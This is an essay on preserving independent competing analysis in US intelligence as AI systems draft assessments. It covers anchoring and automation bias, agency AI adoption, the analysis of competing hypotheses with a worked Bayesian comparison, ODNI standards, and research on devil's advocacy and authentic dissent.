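# Keeping independent competing analysis when AI speeds up high-stakes judgments

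## Competing analysis and the speed of AI output

Competing analysis is the practice of analyzing the same question a second time to reach a separate conclusion, rather than just comment on the first. Intelligence services have relied on it for decades. A wrong estimate of another state's weapons or intentions can help start a war or leave a country unprepared for one, and analysts are as prone to errors of judgment as anyone else. So the services have convened rival panels, told colleagues to argue the other side, and written procedures that require analysts to set out alternative explanations before discarding them. These methods developed when a person often needed days or weeks to write the first answer. AI systems can now produce one in seconds or minutes, and it is no longer obvious that anyone will have a different answer in mind when it arrives.

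### Assessments, overseers and second readings

An assessment is a judgment about something uncertain on which other people will rely. In *AI and Expertise*, William Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst) describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them, because a policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations and a military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles. The stakes are high when a mistake would cause deaths or could not be undone. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, called warning and positive identification a "no-fail mission" in an interview for The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*.

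The overseer of an assessment is whoever is responsible for accepting it, rejecting it or acting on it. That may be the manager who approves an analyst's draft, the commander who sends a boarding party, or the member of Congress who votes on funding. With AI, the analyst becomes an overseer too. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), one retired and two serving CIA strategists, expect intelligence officers to move from collecting and processing data to overseeing AI systems and verifying their outputs. They place this change in the earliest phase of their plan, before AI becomes a collaborator or a strategic partner.

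Much of the checking that assessments receive is review rather than competing analysis. A reviewer checks whether a finished document meets a standard. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a presidentially appointed panel, had selected them after going through hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal CIA review agreed that the 19 fell short of the agency's tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sourcing, argument and the expression of uncertainty. A board can find that a report breaks such rules without forming its own view on the question the report addressed. A review of ten years' work also comes too late for anyone who acted on the older reports.

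A competing analysis works from the question and the evidence to its own answer, which may match the original. Overseers therefore need access to the evidence, because a committee that sees only a conclusion can dispute its wording but cannot develop an alternative. They do not always have that access. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), which drew on eight current and former officials and people with knowledge of the matter, reported that intelligence sharing with Congress and across the federal government had slowed during President Trump's second term and had in some cases temporarily stopped.

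### How a first answer affects the second

Suppose satellite pictures show forty trucks outside a border town and an AI system reports an 80 per cent chance of an attack. An officer must decide whether to pass on the warning.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on later judgment, even when people try to correct for it. For example, an officer who would have guessed 30 per cent from the pictures alone reads the figure of 80, thinks it too high, and settles on 65. Gustafson's *Structured Intelligence Analysis for the Modern Military* describes analysts who cling to initial estimates despite new evidence, and treats this as a predictable feature of human thinking rather than a moral failing. If so, telling people to be careful probably won't be enough.

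Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the officer has a reliable report that the trucks are carrying cement for a new road, but signs the warning anyway. Confirmation bias, which can occur without a machine, is the tendency to seek or overweight evidence for a view one already holds. After accepting the warning, the officer asks for more pictures of the trucks but doesn't check whether anyone is building a road.

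The remaining two terms, independence and verification, describe what a good check would have. Independence is the degree to which one reading's errors are unrelated to another's. Two analysts who rely on the same mislabelled photograph will both be wrong, even if they have never met. An outsider with the same sources and assumptions may therefore add very little independence in this sense, although people ordinarily call a review independent when the reviewers work for somebody else, as the president's advisory board does. Verification is checking an assessment against its sources and reasoning well enough to rely on it. The officer opens the pictures, counts the trucks, confirms the dates and follows the argument from trucks to attack.

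The officer can verify the evidence and still have only one interpretation of it. The trucks are there and the dates are right, but forty trucks fit a construction project about as well as they fit an attack. The officer lacks diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than under another, and such evidence is hard to look for without a second hypothesis to compare.

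### AI at the CIA and other agencies

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave a rare public account of the agency's AI plans on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said AI assistants in the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to look at. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the assistants are due in all of the analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out longer tasks with little supervision.

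Ellis insisted that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with the first item on the list. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence product and the part a busy reader is most likely to read, so whoever drafts them has proposed an answer. The analyst can rewrite that answer, but would then be editing an existing draft. The assistants would also do some of the checking. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists verifying findings among their tasks, and an opinion essay on the national security site The Cipher Brief adds testing conclusions. If similar systems draft a judgment and then help to test it, the value of the test depends on how independent those systems are of each other.

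In the same speech, Ellis disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on whether humans were involved. Defense One says only that AI generated the report, while Semafor writes that no humans were involved and The Decoder, following Politico, calls it fully autonomous. If an analyst chose the sources and checked the report against them, that analyst had at least the basis for a second reading; otherwise, the first person to read the report was already the one overseeing it.

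Semafor suggests that this may have been the first such report anywhere, but the NGA seems to have produced one earlier. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, by mid-2025 the agency was circulating AI-generated products so routinely that it had a standard notice that the product "has not been touched by human hands". Whitworth thought it important that commanders and the president know this. The notice is useful because it lets an overseer know that no analyst has worked on the product, but it does not supply the missing view.

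In a speech on 30 June, which the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), Ratcliffe promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. Acquiring a new technology and completing its security assessment had often taken three years or more, but the agency has now made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. Ratcliffe complained that an older culture too often put process ahead of speed, and also said that only people can decide which path to follow.

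Correcting course along the way is reasonable when buying software, but it suits judgments less well, because an agency can correct only the errors it notices, and a mistaken assessment may look just like a sound one until somebody has a reason to doubt it. Competing analysis is one way to produce such reasons. But it is usually a slow process, so a drive to cut process could easily eliminate it along with the paperwork.

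Other agencies are moving in the same direction. Some tasks at the National Security Agency, which intercepts and analyses communications, take days or weeks, and its cybersecurity chief expects AI to do them "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. According to the essay in The Cipher Brief, the agency already uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. The software helps with sorting and a person still draws the conclusion, but that person reads only what the software has selected. The same essay says that some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

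Outside intelligence analysis, the clearest current parallel is military targeting. In June 2026 the Pentagon opened the way for wider use of AI in selecting targets, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Its revised principles include the possibility that AI initiates an action while people monitor it. Previously, people took the first step. President Trump's memo on AI for defence and national security agencies did not directly settle how much human involvement such uses require. According to The Cipher Brief, AI combined targeting data to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets during the 38-day US air campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day.

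Most of these facts come from officials and commentators who want faster adoption, so the facts are better evidence of where the agencies are heading than of how many analysts now start from an AI draft.

### A fast first reading and a slow check

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a report circulated in the US military that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. The Straits Times reports in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) that an analyst had misidentified the cargo, and that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese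 Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation. Because both a person and AI were involved, the case cannot show that AI made the mistake more likely, but it does show that forces prepared to act on an AI-assisted assessment before anyone had established that it was wrong.

The problem is that the overseer receives a fluent AI interpretation before anyone, including the overseer, has formed another, and that checking the interpretation takes longer than producing it.

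A first draft anchors the people who read it even when a human wrote it, so AI did not create this problem. But slow drafting probably gave some protection, because colleagues had days to argue about the evidence before there was a text to defer to. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US government's National Intelligence University, worries about losing these exchanges, particularly the back-and-forth with mentors through which junior analysts learn judgment. Pfaff adds that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, and that analysts may give them too much weight and accept them uncritically under time pressure. These are an expert's warnings in a short research note, not experimental results.

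A finished document also hides the alternatives, because the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed "do not travel with the document", according to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*. An overseer can ask a human author what else they considered, but when a machine wrote the draft, there may be nobody who considered anything else.

An analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for agencies to coordinate, sources to be validated or the product to be approved, according to an essay on uneven modernisation in The Cipher Brief. Some of that delay is spent waiting for signatures rather than checking. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a quotation appears in the cable it supposedly comes from, but properly checking a judgment such as whether the trucks mean an attack requires going back over the evidence and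 redoing much of the work. Most analysts receive little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them, according to *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for analysts.

Waiting for a full check is often not a solution. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* cites the view of Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, that an assessment is useless if it arrives too late for the decision. An overseer who has an hour to do a day's worth of checking will have to rely on something less than full verification, and the practical question is what that should be.

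There are four main views, and they can be combined. Pfaff, for example, recommends structured techniques, compulsory dissent and the use of several AI models together. Supporters of structured techniques want analysts to follow a written procedure that makes assumptions, evidence and alternatives explicit. One example is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts rate each item of evidence against every hypothesis. Supporters of assigned dissent want to assign someone to argue against the judgment. This could be a devil's advocate, a red team that attacks the judgment from an adversary's point of view, or outside panels like the three known as Team B, which reviewed US estimates of Soviet strategic forces in 1976. Supporters of AI-generated alternatives want an AI system, or "challenger", to criticise the assessment or write a rival one. They argue that machines can now test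 hypotheses at a scale that human labour never allowed. Supporters of independent estimates want the overseer, or someone else with access to the evidence, to write down a judgment before seeing the AI system's output.

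## The case for structured techniques

The case for structured techniques starts from confirmation bias, which misleads even careful people. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), explains in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999) that most of the evidence for a favourite explanation also fits other explanations, so an analyst can collect a great deal of it without ruling anything out. Hardly anyone can keep five or seven hypotheses in mind and work out how every new report bears on each of them, so Heuer has analysts do this on paper, in a grid that most people can fill in.

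The US government took up the argument in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook of structured techniques. It opens with the "mind-set" challenge, which is that analysts have limited minds and only incomplete, ambiguous information about adversaries who hide their intentions. The CIA recommends ACH as "highly effective" when there is a lot of data to absorb, but cites no evidence for this. According to a review by RAND, a research institute, intelligence agencies promote structured techniques to make analysis more rigorous, reduce the risk of failure and let readers follow the reasoning.

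Debora Pfaff's June 2026 note in the CIA's journal extends the argument to AI. Pfaff is concerned partly because generative AI influences how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider well before anyone reaches a conclusion, and does so again each time they go back to it. Pfaff therefore wants agencies to "emphasize or enforce mandates" for dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques, so that human thinking stays at the centre.

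Pfaff makes four other recommendations. Agencies should mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts. They should use several models alongside human judgment so that the tools don't all push analysts towards the same answer. They should train analysts to recognise invented facts, bias and overconfidence in AI output. And they should keep audit logs and review cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

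A written procedure is arguably more useful when AI writes the first draft. Unlike finished prose, a matrix shows the overseer which explanations were rejected and which reports counted against them.

### The eight steps of ACH

Suppose the officer with the pictures of forty trucks outside a border town has an afternoon to spare and decides to use ACH.

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. People are bad at thinking of every possibility, and they can't choose the right answer if it isn't on the list. The officer writes down an attack, a road-building project and a bluff to frighten the neighbouring country. There is no evidence of a bluff, but Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis just because it is unproven. A competent deceiver would leave little evidence, so the bluff stays on the list until evidence disproves it. There is no correct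 number of hypotheses, though more than seven may be unmanageable.

Step 2 is to list the evidence and arguments, including the officer's own assumptions, which often drive the conclusion without anyone noticing. The list also includes things that have not happened. The officer asks what should be visible by now if an attack were coming, and checks whether it is there.

In step 3 the officer draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then works row by row, marking how well each item fits each hypothesis. This is meant to find diagnostic evidence, which fits some hypotheses better than others. The trucks are not diagnostic, because they fit a bluff about as well as they fit the other two hypotheses.

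Step 4 is to refine the matrix. The officer rewords hypotheses that are too vague, considers merging any that the evidence cannot distinguish, and moves rows with no diagnostic value from the matrix to a separate list. The row for the trucks is one of these, although the trucks prompted the warning.

In step 5, the officer works down each column instead of across the rows, and tries to reject the hypothesis at the top. The hypothesis with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely. Heuer gives marks in favour much less weight, because anyone can draw up a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis.

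Step 6 is to find the few pieces of evidence the conclusion depends on and ask what would follow if they were wrong, misread or planted. This may mean going back to the original sources instead of relying on someone else's summary.

In step 7 the officer reports how likely each hypothesis is, not just the leading one. Heuer points out that "probably true" can mean anything from a 55 to an 85 per cent chance, so a commander who hears only the leading explanation may have no plan for the others. In step 8 the officer lists future events that would show the situation taking a different course. Writing them down in advance makes them harder to explain away later.

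Heuer uses India's nuclear tests of 1998 as an example of what the procedure might have caught. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer argues that a proper list of hypotheses would have included the possibility that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. Analysts would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see evidence of a test that India was concealing. That question is worth asking of any report containing the words "there is no evidence that". Still, Heuer chose the missing hypothesis after the tests, and an analyst in early 1998 would have had to think of it unaided.

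### A matrix that gives the wrong answer

Later versions of ACH score each cell of the matrix from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or not applicable. The analyst then adds up only the negative scores. Critics object that this discards useful information.

Suppose five new reports arrive about the border town, and the officer is comparing only two hypotheses, an attack (A) and a road-building project (B). The last column is for the calculation below.

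| Report | A: attack | B: road | Likelihood under A divided by likelihood under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field hospital opens nearby | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The army cancels leave | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Large fuel deliveries arrive | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Guards close the border crossing | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Most of the drivers go home for a holiday week | −2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| **Total of negatives only** | **−2** | **−1** | |

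In ACH, the attack hypothesis scores −2 and the road hypothesis scores −1. The road hypothesis ranks higher because there is less evidence against it.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, treats the same reports differently. The officer starts with prior odds, meaning the odds of A against B before the reports came in. Each report then multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the report if A is true divided by the probability of seeing it if B is true:

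Final odds of A to B = prior odds × ratio for report 1 × ratio for report 2 × … × ratio for report 5

Multiplying the ratios this way is correct only if the reports are independent, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, one report doesn't make another more or less likely.

To convert the ratings into probabilities, the officer can assume that each point doubles the likelihood. The field hospital is rated 2 under A and 0 under B, so it is four times as likely under A. The fuel deliveries are rated one point higher under A, so they are twice as likely under A. The holiday is rated one point lower under A, which halves the odds. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the odds in favour of an attack are 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 1/2 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent.

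Doubling is arbitrary, but any multiplier greater than 1 favours A, because A's ratings add up to 6 and B's to 0. If each point raised the likelihood by only a fifth, the odds would still be about 3 to 1 for an attack.

The first four reports alone give odds of 128 to 1, but ACH discards all four. All four are diagnostic, because each has a different rating in the two columns, so they would survive the clean-up in step 4. The count in step 5 then leaves out the differences that the officer looked for in step 3.

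### How defenders of ACH reply

Defenders can first argue that analysts shouldn't simply obey the count. Heuer calls it a rough ranking, since some evidence matters more than other evidence, and writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also suggests that analysts may sometimes want to replace the marks with probabilities, by asking how probable each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, so an analyst could follow all eight steps and still do the arithmetic properly.

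Defenders also point out that supporting evidence often fits several hypotheses. The officer's matrix, for example, left out the possibility of a bluff, and the omission misled both ACH and Bayes' rule. A government trying to frighten its neighbour might well open a hospital, cancel leave, bring in fuel and close the crossing. Suppose the bluff scores 2 for each of those reports and 0 for the holiday. ACH now ranks the bluff first because it has no negative scores. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule also ranks it first, at four times the probability of an attack, which falls from about 98 per cent to about 20.

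This is a strong argument for listing more hypotheses but a weaker one for ignoring supporting evidence, because Bayes' rule already gives no weight to evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The possibility of deception is a better argument for ACH. If the other side wants American analysts to expect an attack, it can stage the first four reports whether or not it plans one. Those reports then have no evidential value, and only the holiday is left, which favours the road by 2 to 1, the same answer ACH gives. Counting only the evidence against each hypothesis gives roughly the result that Bayes' rule would give to someone who thought all the supporting evidence was worthless. That may be sensible against a skilled deceiver, but the rest of the time it discards useful evidence. An adversary can also plant contrary evidence. A state preparing a surprise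 attack has good reason to send its drivers home where a satellite will photograph them, and a method that counts only negatives is especially easy to fool this way.

The remaining defence is that ACH leaves a record. Two analysts who disagree about the trucks can compare matrices, find the row where they differ and argue about that row. A manager can see which evidence an analyst used and how the analyst interpreted it. This defence is the most useful one for an overseer because it holds even if the count is wrong.

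But the record has a weakness. Heuer tells analysts who disagree with their matrix to add whatever they left out until it reflects their best judgment. That is reasonable advice for someone thinking a problem through, but a later reader may not be able to tell whether the matrix led the analyst to the conclusion or the analyst adjusted the matrix to fit it.

Heuer concedes that no procedure guarantees a correct answer, but he maintains that ACH improves the odds. The few experiments on the technique have been inconclusive, and RAND found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether structured techniques were improving their analysis.

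### Alternative analysis as an obligation

In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act without waiting for such evidence. The act required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis'", of the information and conclusions in their products. Agencies must do so "as appropriate", which gives them considerable discretion. The director must also ensure that agencies regularly conduct competitive analysis of finished products, including those they receive from each other.

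The act also requires regular review of finished assessments by a person or office that had no part in producing them. Under the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, this review should cover, among other things, whether the assessments incorporate alternative analyses where appropriate.

In 2022 Congress tightened the rules so that the director must "require" sound analytic methods rather than just "encourage" them. Agencies must also document substantial differences of judgment in their products, so that policymakers can see them. A separate provision, due to lapse in December 2027, requires annual training in the analytic standards.

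The 2004 act's provisions on analysis name red teaming but no written procedure such as ACH, although people sometimes credit the act with making structured techniques compulsory. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, supplied the detail. McMahon (2024) traces ODNI's formal analytic standards to the act's provision on analytic integrity.

The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to use reasoning techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias" and to consider contrary information. Products should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also name indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely, much as in Heuer's step 8. An analyst could comply by using ACH or just by writing two well-argued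 paragraphs.

ODNI allows agencies to apply the standards in a way that suits a product's "production timeline". This was a sensible allowance for emergencies when people wrote every draft. If AI shortens the normal timeline to minutes, agencies could use the same allowance to justify a thin treatment of alternatives in routine work.

ODNI's newer directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Director Avril Haines signed three days before leaving office, keeps staff responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. Staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. They must also audit their AI systems periodically, keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable and, where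 relevant, design the systems so that staff can meet the analytic standards. Most of these rules exempt free public AI tools that an agency has not modified. Federal News Network reports that a separate ODNI standard, signed in December 2024, sets out how analysts must cite open-source and commercial data, including AI-powered services.

The directive may change. Its risk rules draw on a memorandum President Biden issued in October 2024, and President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 revoked some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026).

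Even in full force, the directive protects an overseer's power to reject an AI system's answer but doesn't require anyone to have another answer ready. The analytic standards require the product to include alternatives, but a person doesn't have to think of them. An AI system could draft the main judgment, two alternatives and the reasons for dismissing both.

### Checking a matrix that an AI has filled in

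An AI system could also fill in the officer's matrix within minutes, with more rows than most analysts would have the patience for, and the result would look like an afternoon's work. But Heuer describes the marks in the cells as shorthand for the analyst's complex reasoning, and here the analyst has done none. The finished matrix gives the overseer another first answer, and its choice of columns may be as hard to set aside as its conclusion.

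The overseer should therefore do step 1 before opening the file. Writing down four or five explanations takes a few minutes, and comparing them with the column headings is probably the best way to notice that the bluff is missing. For step 2, the overseer should likewise first note what ought to be visible under each hypothesis, then look for rows about its absence, because a system that builds its rows from incoming reports can easily leave out what nobody reported.

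The overseer can seldom check every cell, since a matrix with seven hypotheses and twenty items of evidence has 140 of them. But usually only a few rows decide the outcome. In the two-column matrix, the road comes out ahead under ACH only because of the report about the holiday. If the attack's rating in that row were −1 instead of −2, the two hypotheses would tie, and if it were 0, the attack would come out ahead. The overseer can read the original report and rate that row before looking at the AI system's ratings.

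Scoring the hypotheses both ways is also worthwhile, by counting the evidence against each one and by multiplying likelihoods. When the two methods rank different hypotheses first, the choice between them depends on how far to trust the supporting evidence. Someone who knows the sources should make that choice rather than accept the AI system's ranking by default.

Shared sources need a separate check, because a matrix gives each item its own row even when several items come from one source. If one informant supplied the reports about the hospital, the leave, the fuel and the crossing, they may be worth little more than a single report. Counting them as one report with a ratio of 4 cuts the odds of an attack from 64 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The overseer can discover the shared source only if the data remain traceable, as ODNI requires where practicable.

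Finally, the overseer needs to know when the system built the matrix, because it may have drafted the key judgment first and then produced ratings to match. Human analysts do this too, but with an AI system the overseer has to rely on the prompts and logs to find out, which is a practical reason for Pfaff's recommendations on disclosure and auditing. The file should also keep the overseer's own hypotheses and ratings separate from the system's, with the time each was written. Without these records, an auditor could see that all eight steps were completed but couldn't tell whether any person had considered a second explanation.

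## The case for assigned dissent

A written procedure such as ACH still leaves the analyst who favours one explanation to think of the others. Supporters of assigned dissent would give that job to someone else. Colleagues are already free to object, but many don't. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations that members of a military command staff find it very hard to challenge the people around them because they work together for 16 to 20 hours a day, focused on the mission. Someone whose job is to object can do so without seeming disloyal.

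US intelligence considered creating the job of devil's advocate after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, as Marchio (2023) recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*. In their joint watch report of 4 October, the agencies judged major hostilities unlikely in the immediate future. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel two days later. The agencies knew that Syrian troops were massing, but a CIA report of 3 October included a Syrian officer's explanation that Syria feared an Israeli attack, so the build-up had more than one possible explanation. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, thought the agencies had failed to interpret the facts rather than to find them. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, concluded that they needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus.

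Richard Shryock, who led the agencies' post-mortem on the war, made a good argument for using an outsider. He thought analysts had preconceptions, reinforced each other's views and focused too much on the daily reporting. A challenger therefore needed a different perspective more than deep knowledge. The challenger could have preconceptions too, as long as they were "not the same ones as the pros", because the resulting mistakes would probably be different.

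### Four kinds of assigned dissent

A devil's advocate, usually one person, reads the same reports as the main analysts and accepts the same framing of the question, but has an incentive to find faults. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, who ran Colby's interagency staff, had one of his people play the part at a meeting of China analysts. According to Marchio, Graham thought the technique might help most with estimates that had "passed unanimously year after year", and suggested printing the advocate's case in an annex labelled as artificial. Officials disagreed about whether the advocate should start before or after someone had written a draft. An advocate who starts afterwards is as exposed to anchoring as any other reader.

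A red team takes the neighbouring commander's point of view rather than asking what the trucks mean. Its members ask what they would do if they commanded that army, and whether they would leave forty trucks where a satellite could photograph them. One aim is to counter mirror-imaging, which an essay in War on the Rocks describes as the unconscious assumption that an adversary will behave as the planners would.

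Thinking like an adversary takes long preparation. Robert Levine, who joined the CIA in 1985, gives an example in the National Intelligence University's *Proceedings of NIU's Intelligence Studies Summit 2025* (2025). During the 1980s the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, was increasing its forces, which could easily look like growing confidence. But Levine spent months reading secret Pact documents that the CIA had acquired, and found that Pact planners expected a slow, destructive attack that might fail to break NATO's improved defences. They had also come to see their own supplies as a serious weakness. Levine wants red teamers to treat each assignment as a long-term commitment. American analysts who have less than a week in the role may offer little more than American assumptions about how foreign generals think.

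The CIA's Red Cell is a standing unit for alternative analysis, so nobody has to appoint a challenger each time. George Tenet, then the agency's director, ordered it set up two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to an article excerpted on the blog Isegoria, he told its founders, "Tell me things others don't", and asked them to make senior officials uncomfortable. The first members included junior and senior CIA analysts, a case officer and an analyst from the National Security Agency, but no terrorism experts and only one Middle East specialist. They wrote three-page memos such as "The View from Usama's Cave", which speculated about Osama bin Laden's thinking. By 13 March 2003 their report numbers had reached 107, or about six a month.

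The Red Cell's members had unusual incentives, since Paul Frandano, its co-director, believed they were failing if they didn't annoy senior analysts. They also had time for alternative analysis. When the CIA's inspector general reviewed the agency's analysis from before the attacks, he found only one such piece by the counterterrorism centre's assessments group, whose analysts said they "did not have the luxury" of doing any.

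But the Red Cell was less separate in other ways. Jami Miscik, one of its founders, wanted creative people to rearrange the existing reporting, so a false report could mislead them as easily as anyone else. Some members had also spent long careers at the agency. Robert Ovelmen, who became co-chief soon after the attacks, had joined the CIA in 1980 and worked on the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to the biographical note in The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026). Carmen Medina, a senior analyst, thought the early unit lacked perspectives from the developing world.

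It was also somewhat unclear what readers should do with the memos. Philip Mudd, then a deputy director of the counterterrorism centre, didn't object to their content but would ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" The unit's task was to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative assessment. Provoking thought may be useful over a year of briefings, but the officer deciding about the trucks needs to know how likely an attack is.

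A rival panel does produce its own answer, because its members have their own access to the data and write their own assessment. Team B is the best-known example. Panel members can choose their own framing and work without first seeing the main analysts' text. They may still rely on the same flawed sources, and whoever selects the members can largely determine how they disagree. In 2005 the presidential commission on the Iraq weapons estimates called for contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome", but warned against contrarians who only take a harder line, a fault it saw in Team B. Panels are also expensive. The largest option Colby's staff considered was a challenge office as big as the whole structure of national intelligence officers, who managed the agencies' joint estimates.

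### Experiments on real and assigned disagreement

The case for assigned dissent depends on people responding to an assigned challenge much as they would to a colleague who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that they do and ran two experiments in which challengers made identical arguments and differed only in sincerity.

In the first, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. Each then saw only messages that the experimenters had written in advance, in which two of the others agreed and the fourth either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere,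 and others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position. Nemeth concludes that the technique does the opposite of what it is meant to do. But Nemeth's comparison is with people who faced sincere dissent, not people who faced no dissent, so it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no challenger.

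The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate. Participants either didn't know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The advocate who believed the assigned position had no significant effect, even though the sincere dissenter held the same belief and used the same script.

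Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because nobody can persuade a role-player to change position. Similarly, some of the officials Colby's staff interviewed in 1974 suspected that role-playing drove advocates to ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knew it was an act.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, who had more working experience than most laboratory volunteers, in groups of three. In some groups, all three members favoured the same option from the start; in others, they were split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to reduce confirmation bias in the groups' search for information. The researchers identified confidence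 as an important part of the explanation. Disagreement probably made people less sure of themselves, which gave them more reason to check.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested whether dissent helps people abandon a failing course of action. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. They were then placed in three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed, and some groups were given a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, the tendency to persist with a losing choice fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned advocate. This suggests that real and assigned dissent can work together. It is weaker evidence for assigning an advocate to a group that agrees, where managers are most likely to want one.

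### When every member of a group is wrong

Creative ideas and a balanced search don't guarantee a correct answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, therefore asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. The full set of 40 facts showed that candidate C was best, with seven good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But in most groups each member received only six facts about each candidate. These made C look worst, with three good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and two bad. Members could discover that C was best only by pooling what they knew.

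The experimenters asked everyone for a private choice before putting the groups together, so they knew who disagreed.

| At the start of the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |

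Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts rather than 54 per cent. One group that agreed chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. It made little difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

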